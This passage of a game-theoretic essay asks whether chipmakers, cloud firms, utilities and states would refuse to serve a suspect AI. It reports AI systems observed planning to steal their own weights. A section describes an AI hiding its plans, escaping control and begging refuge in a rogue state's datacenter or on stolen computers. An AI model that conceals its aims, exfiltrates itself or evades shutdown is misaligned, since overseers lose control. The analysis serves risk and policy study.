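A company that refuses an AI can lose the customer to a competitor without making anyone safer. *Can we just pull the plug?*, from the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that it is hard to get companies to turn off their revenue streams. How far this raises T depends on the size of those revenues and on what an AI might itself offer a supplier.

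The supplement also gives a reason to expect low suspicion. When AI companies observed their systems planning to steal their own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which an AI would have to copy to escape), they found reasons to dismiss each incident. They might say that the AI was too incompetent to succeed, or that the test was contrived. Some of these reasons may have been good, but a company that can explain away every incident never becomes more suspicious.

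These companies build AI, and a power company or chipmaker has less reason to defend a system it did not make. It would also know less about the system and might have to rely on the developer's account of what happened.

Yudkowsky suggests a further reason in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. He argues that the founders of AI companies and their investors have been selected to be blind to difficulties, because anyone who could be talked out of optimism would not be running such a company. A similar selection could happen among suppliers deciding whether to serve a suspect AI, because the AI will end up with whichever supplier fears it least. Suppose ten suppliers could each serve it, and each independently has a 10% chance of putting the danger below the 6% threshold. There is then a 65% chance that at least one of them does, and one may be enough to keep the AI running even if the other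 nine are alarmed.

### States that fear each other more than the AI

For a state, serving a suspect AI might mean hosting its data centres in return for its help with research, intelligence or weapons. A state that refuses alone could then lose much more than a customer, because its rival gets the help instead.

Suppose that a state that hosts the AI alone gains 100 and its rival loses 100, but that these advantages cancel out if both host it. The danger is the same as in the two-supplier example, so each state expects to lose 500*p* whenever anyone hosts the AI. The payoffs are:

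- T = 100 − 500*p*, when it alone hosts
- R = 0, when both refuse
- P = −500*p*, when both host
- S = −100 − 500*p*, when it alone refuses

The states are in a prisoner's dilemma at any suspicion below 20%, whereas the two firms are in one only between 2% and 6%. The states are never in deadlock, because hosting gains them nothing if both do it. They would always have reason to sign an agreement to refuse, but below 20% each would also have reason to break it. Above 20% they are in an assurance game, but rivalry still means that each needs a lot of trust in the other to refuse. At a suspicion of 30%, each state must think the other more than 67% likely to refuse before refusing is its better choice.

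People disagree about how large the advantage would be. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, sets out the argument for a very large one. A small lead could grow quickly once one side has automated AI research, until that side could interfere with its adversaries' AI projects and develop weapons they could not match. If a suspect AI could give its host this advantage, a rival might see unilateral refusal as surrender.

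By contrast, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025, *Against racing to AGI*) doubt that winning the race would allow complete domination over the losers. In the example above, if the advantage were 20 instead of 100, the game would stop being a prisoner's dilemma at a suspicion of 4%. CNAS (2026), a research organisation in Washington, considers whether and how far China is pursuing AGI rather than useful but less capable systems. A state that mainly wanted the less capable systems would lose little by refusing one very powerful AI. But each government acts on its own estimate of the advantage, and one that overestimates it is as hard to persuade to refuse as one that correctly believes it is large.

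Some writers also question whether joint restraint is desirable. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers that the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House commissioned with RAND, Sarah Kreps argues that accelerating AGI development could enhance strategic stability. A government that applied this view to a suspect AI might prefer joint service to joint refusal, and would then be in the game called deadlock.

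In *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario about the AI race, a committee votes on whether to keep using an American company's most capable AI. The AI has shown signs of misalignment, but a Chinese rival is close behind. In the ending that *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* (2026) refers back to, the company shuts the AI down.

### Why a state far behind has the least to lose

Abraham and colleagues treat the two countries as equals, but they acknowledge that one might gain more from being first or might find it easier to push the risks onto others. The pessimists' argument about refusal is strongest for a state that trails its rivals by a wide margin.

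Suppose that the leaders of a state far behind expect their rivals to dominate it whatever they do. They value that future at −800 and a catastrophe that killed everyone at −1,000, so for them the catastrophe is only 200 worse. If serving the AI alone gains them 30, as in the two-supplier example, they will serve it whenever their suspicion is below 30%, rather than 6%. They can understand the danger as well as anyone and still serve, because they have less to lose.

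The AI's help would probably also be worth more to states that are behind, since it might be their only way to catch up. Such a state might therefore have both a large T and a small felt loss. Warnings about the AI would not be enough to bring it into joint refusal, and doing so would be hard without offering it a better future.

But laggards tend to have fewer advanced chips and data centres, which limits what they can offer a very capable AI. A state that depends on foreign suppliers cannot replace its chips if those suppliers refuse to sell to it, so its willingness to serve the AI may not matter for long.

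### An AI that seeks refuge

An even more troubling possibility is that the AI itself looks for a willing host. *Can we just pull the plug?* argues that a smarter-than-human AI would hide its plans until it could escape human control. By the time its operators noticed, it might have copies running elsewhere. It might have "begged refuge in the datacenter of some rogue state", or worked out how to run smaller and more efficient copies on stolen computers.

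If one host gives the AI refuge, that host may get the whole benefit of the AI's help, which raises the host's T. The other suppliers' R falls, because their joint refusal no longer removes the danger. A cloud firm that fears the AI may then keep serving it, reasoning that the AI would otherwise move to a country where nobody could inspect it.

Suppliers who believe that a refuge exists expect less from refusing together, even if the AI never escapes. But stopping the AI from growing in one poorly equipped country might still achieve much of what they hoped for. Smaller copies would need fewer chips but would presumably also be less capable, at least at first.

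The pessimists' arguments change different parts of the game:

| Argument | What it changes | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The customer goes to a competitor | Raises T and lowers S | Serving pays at higher levels of suspicion, and refusing takes more trust |
| A rival state gets the AI's help | Raises T and lowers S, perhaps by a great deal | The prisoner's dilemma lasts up to 20% suspicion in the example |
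| A state far behind has little to lose | Lowers the felt loss, and may raise T | The state serves alone at up to 30% suspicion instead of 6% |
| Companies dismiss warning signs | Lowers suspicion, and so the felt loss | Evidence does not carry them over the threshold |
| The AI is safer with us than with them | Lowers S | Suspicion becomes a reason to serve |
| The AI can find refuge | Lowers R for others and raises T for the host | Joint refusal achieves less |

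Lowering the felt loss weakens the optimists' appeal to shared fear, and raising T means that more fear is needed. Better evidence might help with a supplier that has a low estimate of the danger. It would do less for a state that already accepts the evidence but expects the AI to rescue it from a rival.

### The danger to a host

Optimists reply that sheltering a suspect AI would be dangerous for the host in particular. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a system of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which rivals use preventive sabotage against any state's aggressive bid for AI dominance. A state that took in a powerful AI could look like it was making such a bid. IAPS also lists the danger that a misaligned superintelligence might take over, so rivals could have reason to act against a host even if they did not think it controlled the AI.

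Yudkowsky's *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* makes a harsher proposal. According to a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, it calls on governments to adopt clear policies that include possible pre-emptive strikes on a "rogue datacenter", but does not call for any specific strike now.

These threats could help because the host would bear the loss without its rivals sharing it. Suppose that being the AI's only host is worth 30 but brings a 10% chance of an attack that does 300 in damage to the host. The expected loss of 30 cancels the gain even if the host thinks the AI is perfectly safe. A host that put the danger from the AI at only 0.5%, too low for appeals to shared fear to work, would therefore have no reason to take it in. If hosting were worth 100, as in the example of the two states, the chance of attack would have to be one in three to cancel the gain.

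Pessimists can answer that a host may not believe the threat. Attacking a nuclear-armed state could start a war that does the attacker more harm than it hoped to prevent, and copies of the AI may survive elsewhere. The commenter made the clarification in a discussion where another participant assumed that Yudkowsky's policy would extend to nuclear powers and objected for that reason. Governments might well hesitate for the same reason. Michael Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

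Threats can also make the AI's help more valuable, because a state that expects an attack has more use for an AI that can defend its networks or design new weapons. Root finds that the possibility of pre-emptive strikes makes competition worse. Rivals would also have to agree that the AI was dangerous, discover where it was running and refuse it themselves. A state has little standing to threaten others for hosting an AI that its own companies still serve, and little reason to help punish a host if it hopes to become the next host.

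The optimists' reply therefore works best against a weak state with few allies, which is also the kind of state that can offer an AI the fewest chips. It works worst against the US and China, which have both nuclear weapons and large data centres. If either sheltered the AI, the other would have to choose between launching a dangerous attack, letting its rival keep the AI's help, and trying to win the AI over.

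## Whether one supplier's choice changes the danger

As in the two-supplier example, fear of catastrophe gives a supplier a selfish reason to refuse only if its refusal makes the catastrophe less likely. Whether refusing is worthwhile depends on how much it reduces the risk.

Let *g* be what a supplier gains by serving, *p* its suspicion and L its loss in a catastrophe. Let Δ be the amount by which its own service raises the probability of catastrophe if the AI is dangerous. A supplier that cares only about its own payoff serves when

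*g* > *p* × L × Δ

and refuses when *g* is smaller. The supplier is pivotal when Δ is above zero. When Δ is zero, so is the right-hand side, however large the fear and the loss. Δ depends on what the other suppliers do, so a supplier that is unsure about them has to use an average. Suppose it would add 0.5 to the probability of catastrophe if all the others refused and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is a one-in-five chance that they will all refuse, its Δ is 0.1.

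### Three cases at the same level of fear

In each case below, a supplier has a suspicion of 10%, gains 10 by serving and would lose 1,000 in a catastrophe. It gains 10 even if it serves alone, whereas in the two-supplier example it would gain 30. The cases differ only in how the danger depends on the number of suppliers.

Suppose one supplier is enough to keep the AI running at a dangerous scale. If all the others refuse, a supplier that serves raises the probability of catastrophe from 0 to 0.5, at an expected loss to itself of 50, so it does better to refuse. If any other supplier serves, its own service adds no danger, so it does better to serve and gain 10. This is the assurance game of the two-supplier example, extended to any number of suppliers. A supplier should refuse if it sees more than a 20% chance that all the others will. This is a modest requirement with one other supplier,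 but with nine others who decide independently, each must be at least 84% likely to refuse.

If there are ten suppliers and each adds a tenth of the 0.5 risk, perhaps because the AI becomes more dangerous with every extra machine, a supplier that refuses saves itself an expected loss of 5 but gives up 10. Each therefore serves whatever the others do, and each ends at −40, although each would have had 0 if all had refused. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it lasts until suspicion reaches 20%. With more than 50 suppliers, even one that was certain of the danger would serve. With four or fewer, each would refuse at 10% suspicion whatever the others did.

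Finally, suppose the AI needs two of three suppliers to keep running. One supplier's choice then changes the danger only if exactly one of the other two is serving the AI. If neither is, selling to the AI is harmless because one supplier can't keep it running, and if both are, the danger exists whether or not the third sells.

| How the danger arises | What the others do | Δ | Expected cost of serving | Better choice |
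|---|---|---|---|---|
| One supplier is enough | All refuse | 0.5 | 50 | Refuse |
| One supplier is enough | At least one serves | 0 | 0 | Serve |
| Ten suppliers each add a tenth | Anything | 0.05 | 5 | Serve |
| The AI needs two of three | Neither serves | 0 | 0 | Serve |
| The AI needs two of three | One serves | 0.5 | 50 | Refuse |
| The AI needs two of three | Both serve | 0 | 0 | Serve |

Two kinds of outcome are stable in the two-of-three case. In one, a single supplier serves and earns 10, and neither of the others wants to join it and bring on the danger. In the other, all three serve and end at −40, and none of them can remove the danger by leaving alone. This is a threshold public goods game, in which a benefit appears only once enough players contribute. Here the benefit is safety and contributing means refusing. *Gains from switching and evolutionary stability in multi-player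 matrix games* (2013) gives the general rule that a player gains by contributing only if the group is exactly one contributor short. A two-player recycling task in *Avatar Exposure and Strategic Coordination in Virtual Reality* (2026) has the same two kinds of stable outcome, one with no contributions and one that meets the threshold exactly.

When the AI needs two of the three suppliers, a supplier's trust that the others will refuse can lead it to serve. It does best to refuse if it thinks each of the others is between 11% and 89% likely to serve. If it thinks the chance is below 11%, it does better to serve and collect the 10, because its service alone would be harmless, but two suppliers that both reason this way bring the AI back.

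Concern for others also gives a supplier more reason to refuse when its choice changes the danger. When ten suppliers each add a tenth of the risk, a supplier that serves imposes a loss of 5 on each of the other nine, or 45 in all. If it gave their losses even an eighth of the weight it gives its own, it would refuse. When one supplier is enough to create the full risk and another is already serving, concern for others gives it no reason to refuse, because refusing would not reduce anyone's losses.

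### Chips, cloud computing, power and state protection

Which case applies depends on the input. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured the concentration of each layer of the AI supply chain with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of the suppliers' percentage market shares. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same concentration.

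| Input | Who supplies it | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud computing | Three firms hold 63% | About 7 |
| High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside an AI chip | Three firms hold the whole market | 2.4 |
| Specialised AI chips | One firm holds about 86% | At most 1.4 |
| Advanced packaging, which joins memory and processor | One firm (TSMC) holds about 90% | 1.2 |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | One firm (ASML) holds 100% | 1 |

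The chip market is thus close to a monopoly. A monopolist's choice always determines whether the AI is supplied. With the numbers above, it should refuse at any suspicion over 2%, and it doesn't have to consider whether competitors would refuse too.

However, an AI can run for years on the chips it already has. If nine-tenths of the danger would come before those chips wore out, the monopolist's Δ would fall from 0.5 to 0.05, and the monopolist would serve the AI at 10% suspicion.

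The suppliers with the fewest competitors are also the furthest removed from the AI. ASML sells machines to chip factories, and it cannot withhold them from one AI without withholding them from a factory that supplies everybody. Refusing would cost it far more than the sales tied to that AI. It could attach conditions to its sales instead, but somebody would have to check where the chips went.

Several firms in this chain could each halt the supply of new chips alone, so each may be tempted to leave the refusal to another. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, distinguished shared goods that depend on the smallest individual contribution (weakest link) from those that depend on the largest (best shot). Refusal by competing firms follows the weakest-link rule when one firm that serves the AI undoes the other firms' refusals, while refusal along the chip supply chain follows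 the best-shot rule because one firm's refusal is enough. In theory, people should be most inclined to leave contributing to others under best shot and least inclined under weakest link. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) strongly confirmed this with the experiments in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*. A chip designer and a packaging firm that both feared the AI might therefore each wait for the other to act.

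In cloud computing, whether one supplier's choice changes the danger depends on the size of the AI. Almost any provider could host a small system, so it needs only one that is willing, but a very large system might not fit at any single competitor. Suppose one cloud firm hosts the whole AI and the danger grows with the number of machines. If the firm thinks there is a 10% chance that the AI is dangerous, it should refuse service if its competitors could replace less than 80% of the machines it withdrew.

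The best evidence on how hosting firms behave concerns Kiwi Farms, a forum known for harassing people. In 2022 a member falsely told Canadian police that a trans activist had committed murders, and a public campaign called on infrastructure firms to drop the site. *No Easy Way Out* (Vu, Hutchings and Anderson, 2023) describes what happened next. Cloudflare, which had shielded the forum from attacks, withdrew on 3 September. A Russian competitor took over and withdrew two days later. Several of the largest internet carriers blocked traffic to the site, which went down completely for about a week in September and again in October. It then returned through other carriers, with its own hosting company and defences. Activity, users and traffic fell by about half.

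In *Reverse engineering hate*, Fong-Jones (2023), who campaigned against the site, replied that four months was too short a time to judge. Her group of 12 volunteers had by then worked for 16 months and counted 42 providers that the site had lost. She wrote that such sites piece together each service from cooperating or unwitting hosts, often through shell companies.

The forum's return suggests that one willing provider of each service was enough to keep it online, but its loss of traffic suggests that partial refusal still did some good. Cloudflare's refusal alone would have changed little if its competitor had kept the customer. When a refusal may prompt others to follow, Δ should include that effect. If one supplier is enough, a supplier whose only competitor now serves the AI should refuse if it sees more than a 20% chance that the competitor will follow. It would be harder to find a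 new host for a large AI than for a forum because the AI needs far more hardware, though it might also be better at finding hosts.

Usually one electric utility serves a given site, so its choice is pivotal there. An AI that ran at ten sites on ten different grids could put the utilities in the ten-supplier prisoner's dilemma. Building a new site to replace a lost one would be slow. Akimitsu reports that a typical new generator in the US waits about five years for a grid connection, and argues that this delay increasingly determines who can build data centres, more than any firm's market share does. But the AI could still rent machines in buildings that already had power.

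State protection looks most like the case in which one supplier is enough, since a willing government could overrule firms on its own territory, but it could not overrule a refusal abroad. By Akimitsu's figures, factories in Taiwan make 92% of the most advanced logic chips, and China produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, a metal that some chips require. China put gallium exports under licence in 2023 and banned their sale to the US in 2024. Governments do withhold inputs, though China did so here against a rival state, not a shared danger. An AI whose host lacked chips would need support from at least two states, and refusal by the state that controlled the chips might be enough to stop it growing.

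### How many people an AI needs

The number of firms an AI could not do without is uncertain. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) identifies about 9,700 organisations involved in AI from public documents, or 4,520 after dropping those that rarely appear. But these include investors, competitors and customers, and the search began from 36 model developers, so the count does not estimate how many firms any one AI needs.

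*How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, published in the magazine *Asterisk* in 2026, is a debate about when AI could become self-sufficient between Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee. In an essay that January, Cotra had defined self-sufficiency as the ability of AIs and their machines to go on making more copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. She thinks AI will more likely than not reach this point within ten years. Lee puts the chance of it happening within twenty years below 10%, and his median estimate is fifty years.

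Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI population takes tens of millions of people, and Lee did not dispute this. Cotra would like somebody to map the whole production process and track how that number falls. She argues that once it is down to thousands or hundreds, a few people coerced by the AI or willing to defect would matter a great deal.

If an AI needs tens of millions of workers, it must draw on many firms in many countries, because no single company or small state could supply them all. If it needs only a few thousand, they could all work for one company. As the number of workers it needs falls, the AI could therefore go from needing most of its suppliers to needing only one, and more suppliers would have to refuse in order to stop it. Suppose there are ten suppliers. If the AI needs nine of them, two refusals stop it. If it needs five, six must refuse, and if it needs only one,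 all ten must refuse. AI Impacts similarly argues that an AI would find it much harder to win over everyone with the relevant skills than to win over a smaller, less scattered group of its choosing.

Lee doubts that the number will fall so far before robots can do nearly everything. He agrees that an AI might one day direct people through cameras and earpieces, perhaps a decade or more before it could do without them, but he thinks it would still need many more than a thousand. If a thousand human bodies were enough, he argues, the AI could get by with robots that broke down every week. Machines may do 99% of a job such as mining, logging or repairing cables on poles, but somebody still has to be there for the rest, so an AI that depends on a mine in Chile needs somebody in Chile. Much of the necessary knowledge is also unwritten. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry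 disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might well need decades to restart the factories.

Cotra replies that companies have good reason to train AI systems on that knowledge, since automating chip production would be profitable, and that more capable systems could work out the rest by trial and error. She expects general-purpose robots to take over the scattered physical jobs. Both would change their minds in response to similar evidence, such as how fast humanoid robots improve and how many of them factories build.

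Both figures cover the people needed to sustain AI indefinitely, including those who mine the materials and build the chips, so neither quite answers the supplier's question. Keeping one suspect AI running for a few years on existing hardware would take the staff of some data centres and power plants, surely far fewer people. Even if Lee is right, a host could therefore shelter an AI for a while, although it could not replace the chips as they failed. This makes the figure of tens of millions less reassuring than it might seem, particularly if the AI could use those years to do serious harm.

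Refusal also starts to lose its force before AI is fully self-sufficient. Cotra notes that AI systems might take control of the world while still depending on people for physical work. In a later post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she observes that removing all the people from any major sector today would cut its output by 100%. Her first milestone is "adequacy", when machines can barely keep a sector going by themselves. An AI that had reached adequacy in chip and power production would survive total refusal, though its output would at first be far lower.

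### When one defector is enough

Each refusal counts most when the AI needs only one supplier, because each supplier then knows that if all the others refuse, its own choice decides whether the AI keeps running. But joint refusal is also easiest to defeat in this case, since a single supplier that puts the danger at 0.5%, or that has little to lose, can keep the AI running. The others then have no selfish reason to keep refusing.

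When ten suppliers each add a tenth of the risk and only one serves the AI, each of the other nine expects to lose 5, instead of the 50 it would lose if everybody served. Each of the nine would still do better by serving too, but a fine of 6 would deter them. If the AI needed only one supplier, a fine of 6 could not bring back suppliers that saw a competitor serving, since each would still come out 4 ahead by joining it.

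A supplier that breaks a joint refusal may mean well. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) models a group of people who care only about the common good, any of whom can launch a project alone. Each person estimates the project's value independently, with random error, and launches it if the estimate is positive. If the project's true value is one standard deviation of the error below zero, a lone decision-maker wrongly launches it 16% of the time. The chance that at least one person launches it is about 50% with four people and, by the same formula, 82% with ten. According to the paper, the same problem arises when any one member of a group can spoil a joint effort, so a supplier that honestly misjudged the AI could spoil a joint refusal.

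Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position become less ready to act alone. They might pool their evidence, or defer to the group or to an existing law. Each person could instead ask what they would believe if their own choice were decisive. A supplier that could keep the AI running alone would ask what it would believe if it knew every other supplier had refused. Suppose it starts with a 1% suspicion that the AI is dangerous, and each of nine others would refuse a dangerous AI with probability 60% and a harmless one with probability 40%. If they judged independently, their nine refusals should raise its suspicion to 28%, far above any threshold in these examples. If all nine were reacting to the same news report, their refusals would count as little more than one, and its suspicion should rise only to about 1.5%. Bostrom and colleagues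 doubt that people can carry out such calculations in practice. A supplier that expects to profit from serving the AI also has a motive to suppose that the others refused for reasons unrelated to danger, such as public pressure.

If any one of several chip firms can stop an AI by refusing to supply it, the most nervous firm decides, and harmless systems will lose their chips too often. A firm that knew this might reasonably wait until a second firm shared its suspicion, even though waiting would delay the response if the AI was dangerous.

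## How likely and how certain the danger must be

Even a supplier whose refusal would stop the AI has to decide whether the danger justifies losing the business. The 6% threshold in the two-supplier example rests on invented numbers. Two published models calculate how much fear would make rival states hold back from advanced AI, one by varying how bad a catastrophe would be and the other by varying how likely it is. Both treat the danger as known, but suppliers would probably be unsure how many refusals it would take to stop the AI, or whether the AI was to blame.

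### Four worlds

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint from May 2026, models two states that each either race towards ASI or pause. Winning safely is worth 1 and losing safely is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, so the loser gets nothing at W = 1 and does as well as the winner at W = 0. If the winner loses control of its ASI, both states get −C. The paper allows C to exceed 1, since the harm of human extinction could outweigh the benefit of any victory. The stronger state's lead (Δ) and the uncertainty about the technology (σ) affect who wins. When uncertainty is low, a small lead nearly guarantees victory, and when it is high, the race is closer to a coin toss.

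A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control. A state that pauses runs no such risk but moves more slowly. If σ is 0.1, racing raises a state's chance of beating an equally strong rival that pauses from 50% to 82%.

The 15% is loosely based on surveys of AI researchers. In one survey of more than 2,700 of them, between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of disasters on the scale of human extinction. Respondents to an older survey put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31%, while median forecasts of extinction are often around 5%. The 15% isn't calculated from these figures, which concern AI in general, so it is best read as a plausible assumption about racing.

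The states can end up in four "worlds". In safe harmony, the only stable outcome is that both pause, and in preemption, that both race. In trust, both of these outcomes are stable, as in the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe. In subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races. The paper's formulas give the borders below as values of C, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1 unless the row gives another value.

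| Situation | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rivals | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | None | Above 8.9 |
| Equal rivals, smaller prize (W = 0.7) | Below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | None | Above 5.9 |
| Equal rivals, more uncertainty (σ = 0.2) | Below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | None | Above 2.2 |
| Leader wins 73% of the time if both do the same | Below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | None | Above 4.3 |
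| Leader wins 88% of the time if both do the same | Below 1.4 | None | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |

A smaller prize and a less predictable race both make restraint easier. A lead has a more complicated effect. By the paper's formulas, preemption extends furthest, to a C of about 3.1, when the leader would win 79% of the time. At that point the laggard has good reason to gamble, and the leader isn't yet far enough ahead to ignore the laggard. The paper, however, describes preemption as strongest when the rivals are close to equal.

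With a larger lead, the leader pauses alone. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time and C is 2.5. If the leader pauses, the laggard can raise its chance of winning from 12% to 38% by racing, so it races despite the risk. The leader still does better to pause, because the only reckless state is then the laggard, which will probably lose, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 15% to about 6%. Between equal rivals, a state that pauses alone cuts the chance only from 15% to about 12%, so neither would do so unless C reached 8.9.

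That mechanism doesn't apply to suppliers. A state that pauses alone may still win and so prevent its rival from building a dangerous ASI, but a supplier that refuses alone prevents nothing if its competitor can do the whole job. Harmony therefore never occurs in the two-supplier example, no matter how high the suspicion is.

Subversion can also occur when suppliers have different amounts to lose. Suppose an established cloud firm faces the private loss of 200 described earlier, so above a suspicion of 5% it refuses service whatever its competitor does. The competitor is a small firm that has no reputation to lose and would gain 100 by serving alone, so it serves up to a suspicion of 20%. Between 5% and 20%, the established firm protects itself by refusing, but the small firm takes the account and the AI keeps running.

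As in the model of Abraham and colleagues, one of the two states always gets the technology, so the states give up less by pausing together than suppliers would by refusing together. When two equal rivals both pause, each has an expected payoff of 0.5. If each instead got only what a safe loser gets, which is closer to the suppliers' position, C would have to exceed 5.7, rather than 1.6, before they could sustain a joint pause.

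The paper argues that the perceived cost of losing control is rising, which would bring a moratorium closer. It cites a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, with over 30,000 signatories, a poll in which 61% of Americans said AI posed risks to humanity, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley in 2023, and President Biden's executive order on AI safety. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so the trend has not been entirely in one direction. None of this evidence measures C, because C compares the catastrophe with the prize, and a government that comes to fear AI more may also want it more.

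### The prize, the risk and the speed of detection

The other model concerns an agreement that already exists. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, study a proposed processor on each AI chip that could prove to outsiders what the chip had done, or stop it from breaking agreed rules. They imagine two blocs that have agreed to limit AI development. Each can keep the agreement, which is worth 1 to it, or cheat in secret. When one discovers that the other is cheating, it abandons the agreement too, and an unrestricted race begins. Winning that race is worth U(W), and losing it is worth 0, the same as a catastrophe. The agreement is stable if

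U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W | D) < 1

P(doom) is the probability that the race ends in catastrophe. P(W | D) is the probability that the first bloc to cheat wins the race. It stays near 50% if the other bloc detects the cheating at once, and rises the longer the cheating goes unnoticed.

Aarne and Petrie suggest 1.5 for the prize and 10% for the risk. The agreement then holds as long as a cheat has less than a 74% chance of winning, which they think reasonably quick detection could ensure. With a prize of 2, the limit falls to 56%. The risk would have to be about a third to raise it to 75%.

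They add that cooperation is stable regardless of detection if P(doom) is above 1/U(W), where U(W) is the prize. But their inequality gives a threshold of 1 − 1/U(W), which rises with the prize instead of falling. The two thresholds agree when the prize is 2, but when it is 10, the printed one is 10% and the one from the inequality is 90%.

Fear counts for less in this model than in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, because here a catastrophe is no worse than defeat. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that states would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI. They expect that accounting for this preference would make cheating somewhat more tempting, since defeat would then be worth more than 0. But one could also leave defeat at 0 and count a catastrophe as −4. In their worked example, a bloc that was sure to win by cheating would then expect a payoff of 0.95 and do better to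 keep the agreement.

The two models also differ on which state is more reluctant to pause. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, the leader is more willing because it keeps its lead during the pause. The agreement that Aarne and Petrie describe preserves a rough balance of power, so the leader gives up its chance of winning. With their suggested values, a leader with an 80% chance of winning expects racing to be worth 8% more than the agreement and would not sign. It would sign if it put the risk above 17%, or if the laggard offered concessions that made up the difference. Among suppliers, the firm with the largest share of the AI's business is in the same position as this leader, since joint refusal costs it the most.

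Fast detection could let suppliers keep refusing at lower levels of suspicion than the earlier thresholds suggest. Suppose two suppliers have agreed to refuse, and each will start serving as soon as it discovers that the other has cheated. The threat is believable because serving is the best reply to a competitor that serves. If discovery takes a tenth of the period, the cheat earns 3 while it is alone and 9 afterwards, for a total of 12 instead of 30. Cheating is then profitable only if suspicion is below 2.4%, rather than 6%. Two suppliers with a suspicion of 4% could therefore keep refusing, although they would be in a prisoner's dilemma if neither could watch the other.

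Chips could report their own use, so detection would not have to depend on people, or they could enforce the rules themselves. Aarne and Petrie note that reporting leaves each side with plenty of unrestricted chips, so if the agreement collapsed, the race could be sudden and very dangerous. Enforcement prevents ordinary cheating, but a state that found a way around it might build up a large lead while its rivals' chips were still restricted. If suppliers relied on chips that would not run a suspect AI, the AI might look for a way around the restriction too.

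### When nobody knows where the threshold lies

People can know that a catastrophe will follow past some point without knowing where that point is. Barrett (2013) explains in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* why this matters for cooperation. Economists usually describe climate negotiations as a prisoner's dilemma, since each country pays for its own emission cuts and shares the benefit with everyone. This can change if countries know the total cuts below which catastrophe is certain, because each country's share can then decide whether the catastrophe happens. If the others' cuts fall short by exactly one country's share, that country will make the remaining cuts, provided that the catastrophe would cost it more. In Barrett's words, "nature herself enforces" the agreement.

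If the threshold could be anywhere within a wide range, a country that cuts a little less than it promised saves money for certain and makes the catastrophe only a little more likely. Each country therefore cuts less, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma again. Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be does not have this effect, because a country can still decide whether it happens and weigh the average loss.

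The argument applies only to countries whose cuts are necessary to stay below the threshold. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* gives China and the United States as examples. A known threshold doesn't guarantee success. Barrett discusses an experiment by Milinski and colleagues in which groups of six players, with €40 each, had to collect €120 in all to avoid a 90% chance of losing whatever they had left. Only five of the ten groups succeeded. Barrett thinks the main reason the others failed was almost surely that the players were not allowed to talk to each other.

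*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested the theory on 400 students in Germany, in forty groups of ten. Each player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each, and each chip paid €0.05 to every member of the group. If the group bought too few chips, every member lost €15. The players first proposed a target for the group and pledged a number of chips, but neither was binding. They then bought their chips. The instructions did not mention climate change.

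When players knew that the group needed 150 chips, eight of ten groups avoided the loss. In each of the other two, a single player contributed far less than pledged. When the loss was a random amount between €10 and €20, all ten groups avoided it. When the number of chips needed was random, between 100 and 200, every group suffered the loss, and only one had contributed enough to reduce its probability, to 93%. Groups that didn't know the threshold proposed higher targets than groups that did, about 166 chips against 152, but contributed only about half as many, 77 against 151.

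*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) varied the width of the range in which the threshold could lie. If a group has bought exactly enough chips to be safe, a player who buys one fewer expensive chip saves €0.95, net of the €0.05 the chip would have returned. With a range ten chips wide, this raises the probability of losing €15 by 10 percentage points, an expected cost of €1.50, so the player should buy the chip. With a range twenty chips wide, the expected cost is €0.75, so the player should not. The expected cost equals the saving at a width of 15.8 chips. The experiment had 500 students, with ten groups for each range.

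| Chips needed | Groups that were sure to avoid the loss | Players who gave at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | None | 18% |

The top and bottom rows match the 2012 results and probably come from the same groups, so only the three rows between them are new evidence. They fit the theory well. In the second row, the six groups that were not sure to avoid the loss still had at least a 30% chance of avoiding it, whereas no group in the third row avoided it.

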